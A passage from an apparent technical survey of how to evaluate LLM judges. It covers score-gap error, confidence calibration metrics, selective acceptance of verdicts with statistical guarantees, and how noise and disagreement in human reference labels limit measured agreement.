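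Different datasets can also have different scales. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, compared translation systems by the difference in their scores. The relationship between automatic and human score differences varied between language pairs, so they decided against calculating a single correlation across all pairs. A mean gap error pooled over several datasets has the same problem.

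Sood raises a similar objection about the judge's own scores. In a public sample of 480 answers, GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of them, and its scores correlated only moderately with GPT-5's (r = 0.39). But when it scored two answers differently, it ranked them in the same order as GPT-5 73.6% of the time, though most of those pairs compared answers to different prompts. Sood concludes that evaluators should use such a judge to estimate how often one system beats another, and should not rely much on the size of its score gaps.

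A smaller set of comparisons on the same prompts shows when the judge's gap fails to match the reference gap. The judge scored ordinary answers 0.54 points above deliberately unhelpful ones, not far from the reference gap of 0.65. When ordinary answers were compared with answers written with a different prompt, the reference gap was −0.09 and the judge's was 0.01. These averages come from only 20 and 15 pairs, respectively, but they suggest that the judge can roughly measure a large difference but misses a small one.

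Sood acknowledges that win rates have a drawback too, because they ignore the size of each win or loss. If a system wins six prompts out of ten by 1 point and loses the other four by 5 points, its win rate is 60%, but its answers are 1.4 points worse on average. A developer who looked only at the win rate would choose a system that sometimes fails badly.

An evaluator can test whether a reference scale is good enough for measuring gap error. They can show raters pairs of answers that are 1 point apart at different places on the scale and ask how large each difference is. They can also recalculate the gap errors with several relabellings of the scale that the raters would accept. If the judges rank in the same order each time, the exact spacing of the scale doesn't affect the choice between them.

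## Whether the judge's confidence predicts its accuracy

A judge can be surer of a small gap between two answers than of a large one. Suppose it estimates that A is better than B by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that C is better than D by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4 because it can't follow D's main argument. If these uncertainties are normally distributed, the judge should be over 99.9% sure that A beats B but only 77% sure that C beats D, although the second gap is 15 times as large.

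An evaluator needs only reference preferences to test whether the judge's confidence predicts its accuracy. The test compares the judge's confidence in each verdict with how often verdicts given with that confidence match the reference.

The gap determines the confidence only if every pair follows a single logistic curve, such as the one Sood fitted to GPT-4.1-nano's gaps:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × judge gap))

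The value of k depends on how the judge uses its scale, so the evaluator has to estimate it from labelled pairs. Sood's results imply a k of about 4. Compressed would need twice Lenient's k because its gaps are half as large. No single k fits both pairs above, since A–B needs a k of about 50 and C–D about 0.4.

A judge's confidence in a score may also fail to predict how far off the score is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev Choice, a model that picks a score level and reports its confidence. The correlation between its confidence and the size of its error was −0.03 across 1,548 verdicts about essays.

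### Where the confidence comes from

**Token probabilities.** Before a judge answers "A" or "B", it gives each letter a raw score, called a logit. If the logits are a and b, the probability of "A" is e^a / (e^a + e^b), and the judge's confidence is the probability of the letter it chose. These numbers are unavailable for many commercial models. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that the chosen letter's probability also rises above 0.999 when the judge has to reply in a structured format, so confidence varies little between verdicts. *VERDI* instead derives confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example from whether its individual checks support the verdict.

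The evaluator can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the wording matters. In tests on general question answering, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models were less well calibrated when they had to write a bare number than when they chose from a set of ranges. Models that reason before answering were generally better calibrated than those that don't.

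**Repeated sampling** estimates confidence by asking the judge the same question several times, with some randomness, and taking the share of replies that agree with the majority. With five replies, the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A judge that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

Jung, Brahman and Choi introduced simulated annotators in 2025 to imitate a group of people with different tastes. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the evaluator prompts the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different annotator's preferences. The confidence is the average probability of the answer that the five runs favour overall.

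### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Let c be the judge's confidence in a verdict, and let y be 1 if the verdict matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. It takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences with each bin weighted by its number of verdicts.
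- The Brier score is the average of (c − y)².
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half.

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Four invented judges, each right on 75% of pairs, show how the measures differ. Two of them, Sorter and Boaster, divide the pairs into an easy half, where they are right 95% of the time, and a hard half, where they are right 55% of the time.

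| Judge | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 95% on every pair | 0.20 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| Modest | 75% on every pair | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| Sorter | 95% on easy pairs, 55% on hard ones | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.77 |
| Boaster | 99% on easy pairs, 85% on hard ones | 0.17 | 0.1933 | 0.77 |

Certain's Brier score is 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.2275. Modest is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones any better than Certain's does. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a judge's confidence helps identify its errors. ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats ECE as secondary to the Brier score for these reasons.

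The Brier score rewards both calibration and sorting. It is a mean squared error, so a judge does best to report the mean of its beliefs, which here is the probability p that its verdict is right. If it reports c, its expected score is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models state their confidence, uses the Brier score because it rewards honest reports. A judge that is right with probability p and states p still has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is the same for 25% as for 75%. A model that guesses among four options and states 25% therefore gets 0.1875 on average, the same as a judge that states 75% and is right 75% of the time. This makes Brier scores from different kinds of task hard to compare. For a choice between two answers, the useful baseline is 0.25, the score a judge gets by always stating 50%.

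AUROC is pairwise accuracy with half credit for ties, applied to the judge's verdicts instead of the answers. Like pairwise accuracy, it depends on order and not on scale, so it gives Boaster and Sorter the same score, although Boaster's Brier score is worse than Modest's.

Exaggerated confidence is the easier fault to fix. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a confidence c, ln(c / (1 − c)), by a constant fitted on labelled verdicts, and Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another. Dividing by 2.68 lowers Certain's 95% to 75%. Neither method changes the AUROC as long as it keeps the confidences in the same order.

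Real judges can also do well on calibration and badly on sorting. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared several kinds of confidence on 2,000 pairs from MT-bench, leaving out human ties. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.096 | 0.48 |
| Token probability, one order | 0.185 | 0.74 |
| Whether verdicts in both orders agree | 0.169 | 0.72 |
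| Token probabilities averaged over both orders | 0.145 | 0.74 |

The judges' stated confidence has the lowest ECE but is no better than chance at identifying errors, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 on all three main benchmarks. All four judges in the study were open models from 2024.

### Overconfident judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. They obtained confidence in three ways, using ten replies for repeated sampling. These are four of the judges, with the range of accuracies across the methods:

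| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, repeated sampling | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77–85% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 74–76% | 0.16 | 0.18 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Repeated sampling made Claude Sonnet 4 look much more overconfident, probably because it gave almost the same verdict all ten times. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

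The study's weakest results are suspicious. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of pairs, while random guessing would get 50%. Its calibration error of 0.74 may partly reflect how the study scored the model's replies.

Tian and colleagues propose a new metric, TH-Score, because people who filter data care most about verdicts with very high or very low confidence. It uses only verdicts within a chosen distance of 0% or 100%, by default 10 points:

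TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in those ranges

GPT-4.1 had 38% of its verdicts in those ranges and was right on 83% of them. It must have been right only about half the time on the remaining 62% of pairs, so its confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy despite the poor calibration. These accuracy figures are more informative than the score. The formula gives 15.1, but the published score is 7.55, and most of the other published scores are also about half of what the formula gives.

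TH-Score doesn't measure calibration, because the formula never compares confidence with accuracy. Certain would get 28.4, since all its confidences are above 90% and it is right on 75% of pairs. Modest would get 0, because none of its confidences are extreme enough to count.

Tian and colleagues also had a model read the other judges' verdicts, confidences and explanations before deciding. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86% and ECE was 0.06, compared with 80% and 0.11 for a majority vote. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 50% and ECE was 0.44, so the results depend heavily on which model combines the verdicts.

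In their study of search results, Yu and colleagues found that token probabilities barely differed between right and wrong verdicts. Gemma's average confidence on the 2019 queries was 0.979 when it was correct and 0.964 when it was incorrect. They conclude that confidence is not a useful signal of reliability. The averages alone don't prove this, since AUROC would be perfect if every right verdict had a confidence of 0.979 and every wrong one 0.964. Their stronger evidence is that when a model reversed its preference after a pair was swapped, its confidence was above 0.95 in both orders about 75% of the time.

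More recent measurements vary with the task. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.74 for yes/no checks, 0.68 for choosing between two answers, and 0.60 and 0.55 for graded ratings. Measurements also vary with the criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports an AUROC of 0.76 for Jev Choice on one test of correctness. But when Jev Choice rated how engaging 59 replies were, 83% of its verdicts were wrong at an average confidence of 0.72.

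How confidence is measured can matter as much as which judge is used. On three Qwen3.5 models, Qi and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49. Their own method, which derives confidence from the judge's written reasoning, reached AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.70 on those models and 0.66 to 0.80 on GPT-5.4-mini.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

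In selective judging, a system accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold. It sends the other cases to a person or a stronger judge. The aim is high coverage with few errors among the accepted verdicts.

With a confidence threshold of 90%, Sorter and Boaster both have 50% coverage and a 5% error rate. Certain has 100% coverage and a 25% error rate, and no threshold can lower that error rate without rejecting every verdict. A user who wants at most 20% errors might accept verdicts with at least 80% confidence. That works for Sorter, but it would accept all of Boaster's verdicts, 25% of which are wrong. The user can use labelled pairs to find out that Boaster needs a higher threshold.

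SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, uses labelled pairs to choose the threshold:

1. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities it gives to A. If these are 0.97 and 0.03, the average is 0.50, so two confident but contradictory verdicts count as complete uncertainty.
2. SCOPE turns the average, p, into an uncertainty score called entropy, −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. This is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.20 when p is 0.95. Ranking pairs by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by how far p is from 0.5.
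3. On a calibration set of pairs with human labels, SCOPE checks every possible threshold. For a target error rate α, a threshold qualifies if the number of wrong verdicts it accepts is at most α × (number accepted) − 1. With a 10% target, this allows no errors in 10 accepted verdicts, one in 20 and 19 in 200.
4. SCOPE uses the qualifying threshold that accepts the most verdicts. If none qualifies, it rejects everything.

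Under the theorem behind SCOPE, the expected number of wrong accepted verdicts is at most α times the expected number of accepted verdicts. The theorem assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from one pool satisfy this. The "− 1" in the third step accounts for one new verdict that may be wrong.

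The proof has a gap, however, because it treats a new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs even though SCOPE chose the threshold to fit only the calibration pairs. If a judge guesses every verdict and attaches a random confidence, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right in about one calibration set in a thousand. With a 10% target, SCOPE then finds a qualifying threshold and starts accepting new verdicts, half of which will be wrong.

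*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains why the standard theorem doesn't cover this kind of rule. Loosening the threshold can admit either a right or a wrong verdict, so the controlled quantity can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for such cases, with an extra error term that grows slowly with the number of thresholds tried and shrinks as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) obtains guarantees for stable algorithms, and selective classification is one of its main cases.

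With real judges, SCOPE came very close to its target. Badshah and colleagues randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 1,000 times. In this table the target is 10%, and the middle column shows the result of treating token probabilities as accurate and accepting judgments with a probability of at least 90%.

| Judge and benchmark | Errors with no threshold | 90% at face value | SCOPE |
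|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-bench | 26.9% | 91% coverage, 25.1% errors | 25% coverage, 9.7% errors |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-bench | 24.5% | 81% coverage, 18.4% errors | 54% coverage, 9.8% errors |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RewardBench | 12.0% | 96% coverage, 10.3% errors | 98% coverage, 9.8% errors |

About 200 labelled pairs were enough to achieve most of the coverage. But when a weak judge evaluates hard material, few of its verdicts can be accepted. On JudgeBench, SCOPE kept only 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts.

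These error rates are averages over many calibration sets, but a user normally has only one. For Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, the error rate on MT-bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it must have exceeded 10% on many individual splits.

### Guarantees for a single calibration set

Jung, Brahman and Choi's method aims for a stronger guarantee, that the error rate stays below the target with, say, 90% probability over the choice of calibration set. It starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the accepted verdicts, and it stops before the bound exceeds the target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers the same kind of guarantee for checking factual answers, and lets an uncertain judge look up evidence before abstaining.

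The stronger guarantee tends to reduce coverage. On MT-bench with a 10% target, Badshah and colleagues measured 17% to 23% coverage for Jung, Brahman and Choi's method and 25% to 54% for SCOPE. Part of the difference comes from the confidence measure, because they based the older method's confidence on votes from five simulated annotators. That measure takes only three values, so the method had to accept or reject large blocks of verdicts together.

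Jin and colleagues keep the step-by-step procedure but train a small neural network to compute the confidence. They prompt the judge with every possible selection from each simulated annotator's five examples, which makes 155 prompts for five annotators, and feed the resulting probabilities to the network. They train the network on pairs of verdicts, one that agreed with a human and one that didn't, and penalize it unless it gives the first a higher confidence by at least a certain margin. A large margin separates the verdicts more clearly but may be impossible to achieve on noisy data, so the training procedure adjusts the margin.

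This raised AUROC from 0.62 with ordinary simulated annotators to 0.70 for Llama3-70B on AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following tasks. It requires about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset and many more judge calls than the two that SCOPE uses.

Jin and colleagues then passed verdicts through three judges in turn, from weakest to strongest, and aimed for at least 85% agreement with humans. The method should achieve this in 90% of runs. These are the shares of runs that did:

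| Dataset | Simulated annotators | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The trained confidence helped everywhere but still missed the 90% goal on two datasets. Jin and colleagues blame such failures on confidence that doesn't rise steadily with human agreement, but this is probably not the whole explanation. If the list of thresholds is fixed in advance, the procedure can reach a bad threshold only by wrongly passing the first bad one. For a single judge, the chance of that is at most 10%. Badly ordered confidences should mainly make the procedure stop early and lose coverage.

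Confidence becomes less reliable when the judge has to pick the best of many answers, as in best-of-n selection. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the confidence threshold in steps, compared all pairs of thresholds, and counted how often the higher one gave lower agreement. For GPT-OSS-120B on Chatbot Arena, this happened 12% of the time with five answers and 33% with twenty, where 50% would mean that confidence and agreement were unrelated. To fix this, they make a shortlist that very probably contains the human favourite, then either choose from it or abstain. This reduced the rate to 4% or less at each stage. If the shortlist misses the favourite 10% of the time and the second stage has a 10% error target, the combined guarantee is 81% agreement (0.9 × 0.9).

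### When the new data are different

Exchangeability fails when a user calibrates on one kind of material and deploys on another. Badshah and colleagues chose SCOPE's threshold on RewardBench, where their judges were more accurate, and applied it to MT-bench and Chatbot Arena. The error rate was 14.9% to 20.3% instead of the intended 10%. When they chose thresholds on those two benchmarks and applied them to RewardBench, the error rate was only 3.5% to 6.7%, but SCOPE rejected many correct verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B's coverage on RewardBench fell from 98% to 67% when the threshold came from MT-bench. The same level of confidence from the same judge corresponded to different accuracy on each benchmark.

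Corrections to the confidence itself can also fail in a new domain. Afrin and Shihab had judges state the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. In their main experiment, with eight small judges, they fitted Platt scaling on one domain and applied it to another, which gave 448 combinations of judge and domain pair. It worsened the Brier score in 34% of them. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain worsened it in 9%. With only 24 test answers per domain, the individual results are noisy, but using labels from the new domain was still better when they repeated the test on answers from a second model.

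Platt scaling from another domain also hurt a better judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before scaling, its Brier score was 0.232, compared with an average of 0.414 for the small judges (lower is better). Scaling from another domain worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while scaling with 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount.

Afrin and Shihab also show that no method can guarantee good calibration on new data without labels or further assumptions. Suppose two new domains look identical and the judge reports the same confidence throughout, but the judge is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any correction would give both domains the same confidence, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Comparing the judge's accuracy in the old and new domains helps little, because the difference was only weakly related to whether the correction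 worked (correlation 0.25, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55). Measuring accuracy in the new domain also takes labels, which an evaluator could use to refit the correction instead.

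## Disagreement and noise in the reference

All the metrics so far treat the reference as correct. But human raters make mistakes and have different tastes, so even a judge that rated every answer correctly would get an imperfect score. The noise ceiling is the best expected score any judge could get against an imperfect reference.

### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the evaluator uses one randomly chosen person's preference as the reference. A judge that always picks A matches the reference 60% of the time, and no judge can do better without information about the person chosen. A judge that reproduces the split by picking A at random 60% of the time and B 40% matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

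Two randomly chosen people also agree 52% of the time, so a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 results fit this pattern. GPT-4 agreed with their human voters 66% of the time with ties and 85% without, while the voters agreed with one another about 63% and 81% of the time. GPT-4 could have achieved this by picking the more popular answer more consistently than the voters did, even without better judgment.

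Asking more people raises the ceiling. This table shows the expected agreement when 60% of people prefer A and the reference is one other person's choice or a majority vote of several others:

| | One person | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that always picks A | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| Randomly chosen person | 52% | 53% | 54% |

The judge gains much more than the person does, because a majority vote removes noise from the reference but not from the person's own choice.

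If the 40% of raters in the minority misread the answers, collecting more votes brings the reference closer to the truth. If they value brevity more than the other raters do, both preferences are reasonable, and a majority vote hides this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how to validate judges on such items, where combining the ratings into a single "gold" label can mislead.

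### How noise limits each metric

Suppose the reference scores in the running example are the true ones, but the evaluator has only a rater's scores, each of which has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. These are the expected results for a perfect judge, which always gives the true score:

| Metric | One rater | Average of four raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 92% | 97% |
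| Weighted ranking error | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mean gap error | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Pearson correlation (approximate) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Nearly all the ordering errors from rater noise occur on the two close pairs, A–B and D–E. A single rater reverses each of them 24% of the time, but reverses a pair with a 4-point gap only 0.2% of the time. Noise affects the weighted error less because small reference gaps get little weight.

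Gap error is higher than absolute error because it includes the noise in two scores. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is √2 times the typical error in one score.

Raters also differ in strictness. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators labelled the same 168 images, and their average scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. Such differences add directly to absolute error. They cancel out of ordering and gap error only if the same person scored both answers. Having one person rate all the answers to a prompt is therefore better than dividing them among several people.

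For correlation, the ceiling is approximately the square root of the reference's reliability, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the items. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.53 for one expert's ratings of counselling sessions and 0.82 for the average of four experts, which gives ceilings of about 0.73 and 0.91. A judge that correlated at 0.60 with single experts would agree with them more closely than another expert would be expected to (about 0.53), but would still be well below the 0.73 ceiling.

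The same formula can correct an observed correlation for noise. The four experts' average correlated at 0.57 with a separate set of single ratings. Dividing by √(0.53 × 0.82) gives about 0.86, so the two sets of ratings mostly measured the same thing. These figures are rough because they come from only 24 sessions.

Some references have almost no noise. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the reliability of their average was 0.996. A judge's correlation with that average can therefore be expected to reach at most 0.998, and noise in the reference can't explain a much lower correlation.

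### How closely experts agree on philosophical critiques

Three of Cooper's colleagues also rated some of the critiques in the rated-arguments dataset. Cooper and colleagues scored these second raters with their custom absolute loss, as if they were judges, using Cooper's first ratings as the reference:

| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
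| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5, the best model at the time, did clearly worse than the first of these experts and probably worse than the other two. The experts' losses include their own noise as well as Cooper's, so a perfect judge should have a loss below 0.139.

A smaller test measured how much of the disagreement would survive discussion. Four people rated 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing one another's ratings, and two more people rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings in writing and in two meetings lasting seven to eight hours in total. The instructions were to change a rating only in response to an argument, and not merely because others disagreed. These are the losses measured against the average of everyone's final ratings:

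| Ratings | Loss |
|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081–0.127 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058–0.069 |
| Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper, after rechecking but before discussion | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Cooper's loss fell by over a third when she rechecked her ratings, before any discussion. She could see the best LLM judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped much less than taking a second look. Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views on how much detail a refutation needs. All but three of these disagreements ended with the raters within 0.3 of each other.

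GPT-5's loss on these critiques was 0.206 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.169 against the final average, so the same judge scored better against a less noisy reference. The experts' final ratings were much closer to that average than GPT-5's were, but this comparison favours the experts because the average includes their own ratings, which they had just spent hours discussing.

The experts' initial ratings had weighted ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024, and GPT-5's had an error of 0.068. But GPT-5's margin of error was ±0.07, so 52 critiques were too few to tell whether the experts or GPT-5 ordered them better.

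According to Epoch AI, the dataset's creators estimate that the correlation behind the public LMCA score has a ceiling of about 0.85, based on roughly 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently. The reference therefore couldn't distinguish a judge that scores about 85 out of 100 from a better one. The dataset has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments, so more than half of the arguments have only one rating, and collecting more ratings would raise the ceiling.

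### One combined label or one more rater

An evaluator with several ratings per item can combine them into one label, such as their average, median or majority vote, and compare the judge's rating with it. The evaluator can also treat the judge as one more rater and average its agreement with each person.

LLMs' measured agreement with humans is higher when they are compared with the majority vote than with individual people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the two methods using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle any number of raters. Using the majority vote raised alpha by 0.08 on average, although the LLMs' answers were the same.

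Comparing a judge's agreement with a combined label to the agreement between two individuals is misleading. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, the judge had a kappa of 0.73 with the majority label of the four annotators, higher than any two annotators had with each other. Its kappa with individual annotators was 0.53 to 0.58, about the same as the average of 0.53 between annotators. The judge was therefore roughly as good as another annotator, although the 0.73 makes it look much better.

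For a fair comparison with a combined label, the evaluator can hold out one rater at a time and measure that person's agreement with the median of the rest. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, did this for three software engineering benchmarks. In two cases, the judge seemed to beat humans until the researchers changed the comparison (all figures are alphas):

| Criterion and judge | Between humans | Judge with the median | Held-out human with the median of the rest |
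|---|---|---|---|
| How well a commit message explains why code changed (GPT-4) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code (Mistral Large) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The older judges scored below the held-out human in all nine of the study's overall comparisons, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also scored below the held-out human in all nine, and did not consistently improve on the older judges.

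### Selecting items by human consensus

Evaluators often keep only the items on which people agree, because these have the most trustworthy labels, but these items are also the easiest. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which uses LLMs to classify texts about US monetary policy, kept articles on which at least two of three human raters agreed. It warns that this inflates the measured accuracy. Selection can also happen before the evaluator gets the data. According to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the three most similar ratings from up to five annotators per item, which makes the annotators look more reliable than they were.

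Selection also distorts comparisons between judges and humans. Suppose two raters give yes/no verdicts and the evaluator keeps only the items on which they disagree. Their agreement with each other is then 0%. A third person, or even a judge that flips coins, will agree with exactly one of them on every item, so their average agreement with the two raters is 50%. If the evaluator instead keeps only the items on which the two raters agree, their agreement is 100% and no one else can score higher.

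He and colleagues found the same effect in real data. On code summaries that three raters had all scored differently, agreement between the humans was near zero. GPT-4-turbo's scores for how completely a summary described the code had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the human median. Its alpha was 0.43 higher than the held-out human's on both Java and Python code.

To test whether selection could explain this, they put a human in the judge's place and used disagreement between the other two raters to select the summaries. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items. So its original lead is not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

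With six raters, the evaluator can use three to select the items and the other three to assess the judge. On disputed commit messages, GPT-4's alpha with the median rating for the "why" criterion was 0.24 higher than the alpha between humans. The difference fell to 0.06 against a held-out human, and to 0.03 when separate groups of raters selected the items and assessed the judge.

Items with full agreement show the opposite bias. Human agreement on these items was necessarily 1.00 when all six raters helped to select them. When the held-out rater was excluded from the selection, agreement was 0.76 for "why" and 0.93 for a second criterion, how well the message described what changed.

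He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for matching the human raters' agreement with one another. For each item, let C be the average distance between two human scores, D the average distance between the judge and the humans, and R the average distance between a random scorer and the humans. The item's weight w is R − C, or 0 if that is negative. Then

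Human-Ceiling Agreement = sum of w(R − D) / sum of w(R − C)

In their example, three people rate one answer 5, 5 and 5 and a second answer 4, 4 and 3, on a scale of 1 to 5. A judge that gives both answers a 4 scores 0.60. A third answer, rated 1, 3 and 5, gets no weight because its raters agree less than they would if they scored at random.

This weighting probably has a selection bias too. Items on which the raters agreed by chance get extra weight, and a new human rater would agree with them less often on those items than they agreed with each other. A new rater exactly as good as the original raters should therefore score somewhat below 1.

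### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the held-out comparison into a yes/no decision. Their test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

1. The evaluator sets one rater aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
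2. This gives the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the corresponding share for the rater.
3. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is high enough, allowing it to fall short of the rater's by a fixed margin because the judge is so much cheaper.
4. The evaluator repeats this for every rater, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

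If three raters give an essay 4, 4 and 2 and the judge gives it 4, the judge beats the third rater on that essay and ties with each of the other two. The share of items on which the judge beats or ties a rater, averaged across raters, can also be used to compare judges. Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of LLM and prompting technique passed.

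The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare when many crowdworkers each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and takes three human ratings of each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and computes alpha again. It repeats this many times with new samples. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than the permitted margin in at least about 95% of the samples.

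The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). If the human alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40 and alpha may fall by at most 0.04. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because the humans then share too little judgment for the LLM to preserve.

They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompting techniques. The second figure may be somewhat high, because trying five techniques gives a judge five chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough. Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the raters, such as a preference for long answers.

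*Judge's Verdict* instead asks whether a judge's agreement with people falls within the normal human range. Three annotators and 54 LLMs scored 1,994 answers, and 36 of the LLMs passed its correlation filter, set at 0.80. For each of these, the benchmark calculates

z = (judge's average kappa with the humans − average kappa between humans) / standard deviation of the kappas between humans

It calls a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. It found 23 human-like judges and 4 super-consistent ones.

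The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. If those three kappas are similar, a judge can fail over a tiny difference in kappa, and testing more answers doesn't solve this. The published z-scores also don't match the stated human average of 0.801. One judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, and the scores as a whole fit a human average of about 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 0.024. If the average is 0.801, the best judge, at 0.813, is only about half a standard deviation above it, so no judge is super-consistent.

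A judge's measured agreement also depends on who rated the items. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* compared several judges with two groups of people who had rated the same items. The judges' correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 with the average of three experts, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 with the average of five crowdworkers. An evaluator with only the crowdworkers' ratings would have thought the judges were all equally bad. *Whose Gold?* (2026) recommends always reporting which group of annotators supplied the reference labels.

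### Confidence intervals and sparse overlap

Even with a perfect reference, a judge's result depends on which prompts are in the test set. Evaluators usually estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of prompts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the metric. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval.

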